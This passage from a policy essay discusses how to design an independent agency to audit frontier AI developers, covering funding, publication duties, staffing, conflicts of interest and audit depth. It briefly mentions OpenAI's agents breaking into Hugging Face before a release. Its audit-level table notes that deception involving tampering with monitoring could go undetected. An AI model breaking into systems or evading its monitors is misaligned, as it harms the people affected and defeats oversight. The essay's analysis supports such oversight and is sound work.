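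The bureau's funding did not protect it from its own director. After *Seila Law*, presidents of both parties replaced the director after taking office. President Biden asked for the resignation of Kathy Kraninger, a Trump appointee, in January 2021, and Trump dismissed her successor, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025. A week later Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director. He told staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $712 million. In April the bureau tried to dismiss around 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a court blocked the dismissals while the staff union's lawsuit continued.

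Congress could also reduce the bureau's funding, and in July 2025 it cut the limit from 12% to 6.5%. In November, government lawyers argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, of which there were none. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought, the bureau's head, requested $145 million, which he had tried to avoid doing. The bureau's staff were still fighting in court to keep their jobs. After *Slaughter*, Congress could not solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission whose members were protected from removal at will.

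An AI audit agency's funding law could avoid one of these weaknesses by providing a fixed sum every year without requiring a request. The law could not force the head to spend the money well. If a president can replace the head at will, separate funding mainly protects the agency from the legislature.

### A ban on instructions about individual findings

American law has a narrower version of Sweden's ban on deciding individual cases for an agency. The treasury secretary may not intervene in a matter before the Comptroller of the Currency, including a case against a particular bank, unless another law specifically allows it. The Comptroller runs a bureau of the Treasury without a board, so even part of a ministry can have this protection.

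The American rule has the same gap as the Swedish one. It restrains the secretary but not the president, who can dismiss the Comptroller.

A ban on instructions also does little about pressure that nobody expresses as an order. Germany's state governments supervised the authorities that enforced data protection rules against private companies, and Germany argued that this supervision only ensured that the authorities obeyed the law. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany without finding that any government had interfered. The mere risk of political influence was enough, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its supervisors.

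That reasoning applies to the informal reporting at CAISSI. If staff tell a White House office every week what they are finding, they may soften their findings without being told to. A law could address this by requiring the agency to record every contact with ministers or their staff about an unfinished audit, and to publish the record with the report. Officials would still have unrecorded conversations, but anyone caught hiding one would have broken a clear rule.

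A department's own policy is a poor substitute for a law. According to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in September, the Commerce Department issued a new scientific integrity policy on 19 August that dropped its commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. The policy applies to the department and its agencies. The letter is mainly about the census and economic statistics and gives no example from AI testing, but it shows how quickly a department can withdraw a commitment that exists only in its own policy.

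### A duty to publish

Findings are easy to change before anyone outside the government has seen them. Requiring the agency to publish them makes interference more visible, and this works best when the law also sets the date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its employment reports in advance, so Trump could punish McEntarfer for the figures but could not stop the public from seeing them. AI audits don't follow a monthly timetable, but a law could require the agency to publish each report within 60 days of finishing it, whatever its conclusions.

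The duty to publish needs an exception for security flaws that a developer has not yet fixed, but a government can stretch that exception to withhold other findings. The Pentagon has an independent office that tests whether new weapons work. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office took its public reports off its website, although the law requires it to post its annual reports online. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, even for reports that had been public for years. A defence official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together American weaknesses. That danger is real, but officials could use the same reason to withhold almost any AI audit. The department had already cut the office's staff by 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, so the office would have had less to publish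 anyway.

The law could limit the exception by requiring the agency to publish a short summary immediately, state how much it is withholding, and release the rest once the developer has fixed the flaw. An outside body, such as a court or a committee cleared to see secret information, would have to check that the reasons for withholding were genuine.

Outsiders can request documents under freedom-of-information law, but the process is slow and uncertain. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, publicly where possible, how it decides to restrict access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The government had already written a framework for testing such models but had not disclosed its contents. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the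 government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the most important documents.

Publishing jointly with another country may also help protect findings from political control. If the British and American testers have both signed a report on Kimi K3, neither government can suppress it without the other noticing. This works only while both governments want to cooperate, and it gives each of them a chance to delay publication.

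### Direct access to the legislature

If an agency's head can write to parliament without the minister's permission, they can turn to it when a minister tries to suppress a finding. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute have no such right, but the US Comptroller of the Currency can submit testimony to Congress without any official's prior approval, as long as it states that the views are the Comptroller's own.

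American law gives stronger protection to inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside each department. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem to the department head, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not change it. Under a similar rule, legislators would receive an AI auditor's report of a danger within a week.

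The right protects the agency's findings only while the person who holds it stays in office. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given the notice and dismissed them again.

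Legislators also have to use what they are told. Khanna and the five senators who wrote about AI testing in the summer of 2026 could ask questions and set deadlines, but they were in the minority, and a committee's majority normally decides whether to compel an answer. This problem can be worse in a parliamentary system, because the same party usually controls the government and the committees. An agency should therefore be able to send its findings to opposition members as well as to the chair.

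According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would write CAISSI's existing duties into law and order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. An administration could then no longer abolish those duties on its own. But after *Slaughter*, the bill could give the director little protection if the centre gained real powers over companies.

### Keeping promotion and oversight apart

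A ministry that wants an industry to grow will sometimes find safety inconvenient. CAISSI is in an awkward position because it sits within the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote economic growth. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. A friendly contact point makes sense while developers take part voluntarily, but it would make less sense for an auditor who has to tell one of them that its claims are false.

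The best-known American example of this conflict is the Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Interior Department with a single director and no board. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected more than $10 billion a year from them, and enforced the safety rules on their rigs. New wells increased this revenue, so delaying one for a safety check reduced it.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while drilling a well for BP. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service. One new office would collect the revenue, another would handle leases and development plans, and a third, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, would inspect the rigs. The reorganisation was complete by October 2011, and none of the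 three bodies had a governing board.

So a government can separate these roles quickly, without a board or a new law. But a later secretary could undo Salazar's separation just as easily by ordering a merger. The separation was also incomplete, because the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, who served under an interior secretary who still wanted both safe rigs and oil revenue.

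In January 2011, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety. It recommended going further by creating a safety agency inside the Interior Department. The agency's head would be technically qualified, serve a fixed term and be protected from political interference. Congress did not create the agency. The commission also found that the regulators lacked the money and technical training to keep up with deep-water drilling, a problem that no reorganisation could fix.

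The break-up removed the most direct conflict, in which the same director answered for revenue and inspections, but left the others. The Government Accountability Office found in a 2016 report, *Interior's Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Restructuring Has Not Addressed Long-Standing Oversight Deficiencies*, that the new bureau still had weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. It is hard to say how much worse the old bureau would have done.

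Moving an AI auditor out of the business ministry would deal with one conflict of interest but could create another. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving CAISSI to the department responsible for energy, war or foreign affairs. These departments have useful expertise, and the Energy Department has supercomputers. But a defence ministry also buys AI systems, so an auditor there might have to criticise a product that its own minister had just ordered. Every location in government involves some conflict of interest, so a designer has to choose one whose conflict the other safeguards can handle.

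### Does legal independence lead to independence in practice?

Researchers usually measure an agency's legal independence by giving its statute points for features such as a long term for the head, protection from dismissal, and agency control over budget and staff, then combining the points into an index. Independence in practice is harder to observe because a successful threat leaves no trace. Most studies therefore use signs such as how often agency heads lose their jobs or how many have links to a political party.

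*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Argentina changed its governor almost once a year on average. The study suggests that a statute protects an official only where governments are used to obeying statutes. However, some governors may have lost their jobs because inflation was high, so the link between turnover and inflation does not prove that political control caused the inflation.

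Two studies of European regulators reached different conclusions about how much legal independence matters. Martino Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence After Delegation*, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its links with similar agencies abroad also mattered, presumably because older agencies have reputations to defend and colleagues who would notice interference. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, used data on chief executive appointments at Western European agencies and found that legal independence did make agencies more independent in practice, as did a strong rule of law and a political system in which several parties or institutions can block a decision.

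These findings can be reconciled, because a factor can make independence more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. Maggetti also studied a few agencies in detail, while Hanretty and Koop looked for an average effect across many.

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments to over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He found that the more independent an agency was in law, the more likely the government was to appoint someone with ties to a governing party. Ministers who cannot give orders to an agency's head have more reason to choose someone who already agrees with them. A party member may still act independently once in office, especially with a secure term, and the data do not show what the appointees decided. But a law that protects the head and lets ministers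 choose anyone could protect their allies from the next government.

The three studies of regulators mostly consider the legal protections for independence together, so they cannot show whether a ban on instructions works better than a fixed term, or whether either works better for a single head than for a board. None of them covers an agency that tests AI models. Such an agency would be young and would at first have few foreign counterparts. Maggetti's evidence suggests this would leave it more exposed to political control than an old regulator with the same statute.

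## How can it hire skilled auditors who are independent of the AI companies?

An agency that is free to publish its findings may still find very little if too few of its staff understand frontier models. In July 2026, days before its enforcement powers took effect, the EU AI Office had only 145 staff in six teams (Soares). Its AI safety unit, which evaluates the most capable models, had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Other counts that month put the unit at 37 or 38. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). By any of these counts, the unit would have only seven or eight people per developer even if it oversaw just five developers.

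A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech website AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter. To reach 160 by the end of 2030, the unit would need a net gain of about 31 people a year. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for at least 200 people across the safety and compliance units, which had a combined 72 in July 2026.

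The European Commission plans to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) put the number at 38 and described the expansion as already under way. But according to the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the jobs depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or stop the recruitment. The posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of new model evaluators will be well below 40.

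Longer-term growth may be harder to pay for. In February 2026, ministers from nine EU countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, sent a letter objecting to the Commission's plan to add 2,500 staff between 2028 and 2034, at a cost of €1.4 billion (reported in Portfolio's *Lázadás az EU-ban*, 2026). They argued that the Commission should show the restraint it asks of national governments. Their objection was to the Commission's overall growth rather than to AI oversight in particular, but a unit inside a large civil service can lose posts in a dispute over the size of the whole service.

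### Why the EU struggles to recruit

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, on which staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave its managers little room to offer an exceptional candidate more. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published by the Swedish business site Dagens PS, also attributes much of the recruitment delay to those scales.

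Pay is one of several obstacles to hiring. Transformer found that the process took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission only hires EU citizens, and it is under political pressure to balance their nationalities, although no rule seems to require this. Many European AI researchers live in London, Paris or the United States and don't want to move to Brussels.

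The AI safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 that the job had gone to Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but had not worked directly on AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (2026), which relays a Politico report. That need not be a problem, because the unit also needs someone who knows how to get an enforcement case through the Commission, but it does make the scientific adviser more important. Applications for that post closed in December 2024, and it was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken it, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

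### How the UK Institute pays more

The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025. Roughly 90 of them were technical staff, and that number has since passed 100. Its job adverts in 2025 offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $87,000 to $193,000). The Institute pays an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical allowance". At the top of the range, the salary was about £69,000 and the allowance about £76,000. For years, British public bodies needed a Treasury minister's approval to pay anyone £150,000 or more, which may explain why the range stopped just below that.

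The Institute's best-paid engineers therefore earned about a fifth of $1 million. British managers can earn more than that without working on AI models. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office advertised a job promoting the use of AI across government at up to £163,000 (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*).

Even so, the Institute attracted people such as Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join it. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The Institute's first £100 million in funding was more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. Transformer found that at least two people had moved from the AI Office to the Institute in 2025, and that at least one of the AI Office's safety researchers had come from the Institute.

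The Institute and its American counterpart both made recruiting people with experience at frontier developers a performance target, according to *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Within three months, the Institute's recruits had more than 50 years of such experience between them. A target like this brings in skill quickly, but each person hired to meet it has former colleagues, and perhaps shares, at a company the agency has to judge.

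### Which agencies can set their own pay

A ministry unit normally has to pay its staff on civil service grades. The Institute's allowance is an exception that the government granted and could withdraw, for instance if other officials complain that a 28-year-old engineer earns more than their director. A statutory agency can have a firmer right to pay more if that right is written into its law, as it is for Canada's Superintendent of Financial Institutions.

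The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market and is run by five commissioners, shows how much pay can matter. Its staff used to be on the ordinary federal pay scale, while the banking regulators could pay more. About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to a 2001 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. Congress let the SEC set its own pay in 2002, and turnover fell, though Wall Street was also hiring fewer people by then because the stock market had slumped.

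An agency can have the freedom to set its own pay without having a board or being separate from its ministry. The US Comptroller of the Currency, for example, can set staff pay outside the ordinary scale despite being part of the Treasury. Separation does not guarantee this freedom. Most EU agencies follow the same staff rules as the Commission, so turning the AI Office into an agency would not change its pay scales. The European Central Bank is an exception because its statute lets it set its own terms of employment.

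An EU agency, however, could offer auditors longer contracts than the Commission does. The Commission's 2027 recruits will get one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), another job advert, says that such limits generally apply in EU institutions such as the Commission, while agencies can sometimes offer contracts with no end date. If all 160 people in an enlarged unit had six-year contracts, the unit would lose about 27 a year even if nobody resigned. Auditors who know they will have to leave also have a reason to think early about their next employer, who may well be a developer. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, quoted by tportal, wants the Commission to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

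No public agency is likely to match the companies' pay. Sixty auditors on $1 million each would cost about £45 million a year, more than two-thirds of the UK Institute's reported budget of £66 million. An agency could still pay a few people very well and attract the rest with interesting work, early access to new models and a sense of public duty. It would have to accept that many good people will leave for a developer after three or four years.

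### Borrowing people instead

An agency that can't hire enough experts can borrow them on secondment, where they work for the agency temporarily but keep their job elsewhere. This is quick, and it avoids the pay scales because the other employer often pays the salary. But secondees know they will go back to that employer, which may make them less independent. For example, EU institutions borrow many officials from national governments, and a French official on loan to the AI Office might find it awkward to write a damning report on Mistral, the leading French developer.

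Staff on loan from companies are riskier. Britain's four largest accountancy firms lent staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law. In 2013 the Public Accounts Committee complained that these staff then used their inside knowledge to advise clients on paying less tax, and pointed to a KPMG brochure that advertised its staff's part in developing the rules. The firms replied that their staff had only given technical advice and that ministers had made the policy. An engineer on loan from an AI developer would learn how the agency's auditors look for faults, which would be very useful to the developer at its next audit.

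Using contractors creates a different dependence. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help the AI Office evaluate dangerous capabilities. Few organisations can do this work, and some of them also test models for the developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that an outside assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from a single company. Such an assessor would hesitate to tell the government something that could drive away its largest customer. Individuals also move between working for developers and working for governments. Wout Schellaert ran safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left it, according to tportal. Such moves are normal in a small field, so the agency needs to know about them but can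 hardly forbid them.

If contractors do all the difficult tests, the agency may also lose the ability to tell whether the results are any good. It needs at least a few permanent staff who could have run the tests themselves.

#### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The AI Office can also consult the part-time scientists on its panel. According to *Concurso para peritos do painel científico da IA da Comissão Europeia*, a notice from Portugal's research funding agency, FCT, members need a doctorate or equivalent experience and must be independent of any AI provider. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew, and 80% must come from EU or European Free Trade Association countries.

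The panel gives the AI Office access to professors who would never join it full time, but they have other jobs and may be busy with exams when an urgent evaluation comes up. An independence rule also has to define which ties count. Many university laboratories depend on grants or free computing from AI companies, so a professor who has never worked for a developer may still worry about losing that support.

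Research on the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration suggests that financial ties to a single company are more closely linked to bias than ties to several competitors. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had odds about five times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. The money did not necessarily change anyone's vote, since experts may have formed ties with a company because they already liked its drugs. Still, an AI audit agency would have more reason to worry about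 a professor who takes computing credits from one developer than about one who takes them from all five.

### Shares in AI developers

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an engineer who joins the agency may still own part of a developer. If an auditor holds $2 million in shares of developer A, and a harsh report on A would reduce their value by 5%, the auditor would lose $100,000, perhaps a year's pay.

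The usual remedy for a financial conflict of interest is recusal, in which an official stays out of any case that affects their own finances. In the United States, failing to do so can be a crime. Recusal works poorly when an industry has only a few companies. An auditor with a financial stake in developer A could stay out of A's audits and still benefit from a harsh report on developer B, if it drives B's customers to A. To avoid that, the auditor would have to stay out of nearly every audit.

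It is simpler to make auditors sell their shares in AI companies. The US Food and Drug Administration forbids many of its staff to own shares in companies it regulates, and American tax law lets officials who have to sell postpone the tax on their gains, so that public service does not cost them a large part of their savings. But if a developer is not listed on a stock exchange, its former staff usually have to wait until the company organises a sale.

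Exit agreements can give a developer power over people who have left. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, apologised, and released former staff from the promise. An auditor bound by such an agreement could not report honestly on OpenAI. An AI audit agency should read every recruit's exit agreement before hiring them, and the law should make such promises unenforceable against public auditors.

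The problem may soon become easier to solve. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares. Staff normally have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, so an agency could let recruits keep their shares until then and exclude them from audits of the frontier developers in the meantime. Listings would also make some engineers rich enough that a civil service salary would not deter them.

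A single-head agency also needs someone else to rule on the head's investments. A minister might quietly grant an exception in return for a favour, so a parliamentary committee or an independent ethics official should approve any exceptions and publish them.

### Jobs at developers, before and after

A recruit from an AI company can remain loyal to former colleagues even after selling shares in the company. Agencies usually deal with this by keeping recruits off their old employer's cases for a year or two. For AI audits this would waste some knowledge, because somebody who has just left a developer knows best where its weaknesses are. The recruit could still tell the agency's other auditors where to look, as long as somebody else reached the conclusions.

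Future jobs are harder to deal with, since nobody knows where an auditor will go next. In 2004 a US Senate subcommittee reported on Riggs Bank in Washington, which had hidden money for Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. The government's lead examiner at the bank had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering, then retired in 2002 and took a job there. He denied acting improperly. Also in 2004, Congress barred senior bank examiners from joining a bank they had recently supervised until a year after they leave the government.

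Such a ban is called a cooling-off period. The EU's version is more flexible. For two years after leaving, staff must tell their institution about any new job. The institution can forbid the move or attach conditions if the job is related to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests. This lets the Commission treat a junior paralegal differently from a lead investigator, but it also lets a manager approve nearly every move to avoid disputes.

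#### Are officials lenient towards future employers?

Economists have tested two opposing ideas about the "revolving door" between regulators and companies. Officials who want a job in the industry may go easy on it to make friends. Or they may be especially strict, because companies want to hire people who have shown their skill.

Some evidence supports the second idea. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough each case was, for example by whether the SEC sued the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. However, the study found some signs of leniency among those based in Washington.

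*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US patent office granted roughly 10 to 20% more patents to companies that later hired them. Examiners who moved to private jobs had also been more generous to other possible employers, and the patents they granted were of lower quality. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found a similar pattern at credit rating agencies. Analysts inflated their ratings of companies they were about to join, compared with rival agencies' ratings of the same companies, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

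None of these researchers could assign jobs at random, so part of each result may reflect what kind of person gets hired. But the findings are compatible when you consider who did the hiring. The SEC's lawyers went to law firms, which profit from knowing how a tough prosecutor thinks and lose nothing when the SEC is strict. The patent examiners and credit analysts went to the companies they had judged. AI auditors would mostly be in the same position as the examiners and analysts, because a frontier developer is the obvious place to use their skills. They would also have some reason to be strict, since finding a fault that a developer's own engineers had missed looks impressive on a CV.

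#### What this means for the rules

The evidence supports barring auditors from taking jobs at a company they recently audited, but is much weaker for barring them from the whole industry. A broad ban would also discourage applicants. Under the narrower ban, most jobs would stay open to auditors if the agency assigned each of them to only one or two developers at a time. Koivula and Tlaie suggest moving assessors to a different company after a set period, much as British listed companies have to change their accountants. They also want more than one person to check each assessment, and a protected way for assessors to report attempts to interfere.

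In the United States, many federal officials face stricter cooling-off rules once their salary passes a certain level. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used federal payroll data to show that an unusual number of salaries stop just below that level. In the agencies where outside jobs were most attractive, about a third of regulators seemed to have given up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the stricter rules, and these regulators issued fewer and less costly regulations. An AI audit agency should therefore base its cooling-off rules on the work people have done, which they cannot adjust as easily as their pay.

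The agency could also pay former auditors while they are banned from working for the companies they audited. If ten senior auditors left each year and each received £145,000, this would cost £1.45 million a year, about 2% of the UK Institute's reported annual budget. That would be cheaper than raising everyone's salary to make up for the restriction.

An even cheaper rule could have the agency review an auditor's last year of work on a developer when the auditor leaves to work there. Since 2010, American law has required credit rating agencies to do the same with an analyst's recent ratings of a company when the analyst leaves to join it. The review would come too late to stop a model's release, but auditors who expected it would have a reason to be careful.

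### Free access and computing credits

An agency can depend on a developer even if none of its staff do. Britain's planned laboratory for tracking biological threats is part of a national initiative that received £165 million in the autumn 2026 budget. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model access and usage credits. The companies could therefore contribute more than the government, although credits probably cost them less to provide than their list price.

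It would be odd to refuse help with such work, but a minister who accepts credits from AI companies has a reason not to annoy them, and the same government tests their models. A laboratory that builds all its software around one company's model would also find it expensive to switch if the credits stopped. There is no evidence so far that the arrangement has affected any test.

Credits for testing a developer's own model are different, because nobody can audit a model without running it. A law can require the developer to provide the computing, much as the law requires a company to open its accounts. If access is left to the developer's discretion, the developer could weaken the audit by offering 500 test runs when the auditors need 30,000, supplying a version with extra safeguards, or reading the auditors' questions and training the model to answer them well.

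The EU has moved furthest from relying on companies to grant access voluntarily. Before August 2026, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, depended on an offer from Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model, but the AI Office can now demand access by law. This right may have a large gap, however. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. European auditors may therefore still need a company's permission to examine a model in development.

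## Which design would suit an agency that audits frontier AI developers?

An agency that needs a company's permission to examine an unfinished model cannot promise to find the model's faults before release. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but the auditors would then handle some of the industry's most valuable secrets and often have only weeks to reach a conclusion.

### What the work demands

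Auditors would read material that developers keep even from most of their own staff, such as records of how a model behaved in failed tests. They would have to work fast, because a developer will not willingly hold back a finished model for six months while its competitors release theirs. Few people have the skills to do this work. Perhaps only five companies would be audited, so no case would be routine, and every harsh finding would affect a large employer whose chief executive can call the minister.

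Some findings would also be state secrets. If auditors find that a model can break into a power grid's control systems, their notes would be useful to a hostile government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no examination of an American brokerage firm ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every developer's models would also become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

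These demands conflict. A small agency with one person in charge can more easily keep secrets and act quickly. The companies' power is a reason for legal protections, but some of these take time. National security is a reason to keep the agency close to ministers, but they may also want its findings softened.

### How the demands grow with depth

How much they conflict depends on how deep the audit goes. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

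| Level | How long it takes | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with some safety filters off, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides, including other models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
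| High | Several years | The inner workings of every model, the training data, and internal messages about safety | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and inspections of buildings at short notice | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

Auditing five developers at the moderate level twice a year would cost at least $10 million, based on estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain. That is about as much as CAISSI's whole budget but a small fraction of what developers earn, so if the estimates are roughly right, money is not the main obstacle.

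Time is a bigger problem. Most American proposals for checking models before release allow about 30 days. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model and let it take 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is enough for a limited audit but not for a moderate one. A limited audit might establish that a model doesn't help with cyberattacks in the auditors' tests, but not whether the company has a more dangerous model that it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

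An agency could do a better audit in 30 days if it already knew the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing things, such as management and physical security, once or twice a year, and reviewing new models as they appear. Auditors who had spent the autumn working inside a developer would only need to test its new model in March. American bank examiners already work this way at the largest banks. But examiners who work closely with a bank's staff may start to adopt the bank's point of view.

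Audit conclusions also go out of date. A developer can change a model's safety filters a week after the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when something important changes. An agency that certified each model only once would soon be vouching for models that had changed since the audit.

The deeper levels also need more independence. Brundage and colleagues generally prefer private auditors, and for a limited audit they would accept one private organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest. At the high level, someone other than the developer has to pay, and an oversight body must see the uncensored reports. At the very high level, they think governments will probably have to take part, because the work needs security clearances and enforcement powers.

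In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only limited audits were already practical. They expected moderate audits to become feasible by mid-2026, and the two deepest kinds possibly in 2027 if investment began soon. An agency that opened today would therefore start with shallower audits than its law should eventually allow.

### Should the agency audit developers or inspect their auditors?

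A government could employ the auditors itself, or license private firms to do the audits and then check their work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves when the information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to verify, the risks were poorly understood and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, officials help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and officials supervise those bodies.

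Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the safety-critical tests that require looking inside a model. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and security, and run tests that need only a model's answers. A jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

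They acknowledge that their study describes what governments do and does not measure how well it works. Aviation illustrates the difference. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a single-head agency, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the plane's new flight-control software to assess it independently.

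The recommendation on security audits is also debatable. Many private firms are good at testing computer security, but a report on how to steal a frontier model is at least as sensitive as the model's test results.

#### Illinois requires audits, and California registers auditors

Two American states have begun to build a system of private auditing. The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's safety requirements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the first state law to require such audits.

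The Act gives auditors a right to all the material they reasonably need. It forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. It can also make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions may be sensible security, but they would make the auditors' reasoning hard to check later.

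Auditors in Illinois will mainly check whether a developer has followed the safety plan it wrote. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the developer secures its unreleased models, but a developer could pass by carefully following a weak plan.

The state may never see the full audit report. The developer publishes a redacted version and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who can ask for more access but may still get a redacted text. The Act does exempt unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to see some of them. The penalty for a first skipped audit is at most $1 million, according to Levi and colleagues, which is about what a moderate audit would cost.

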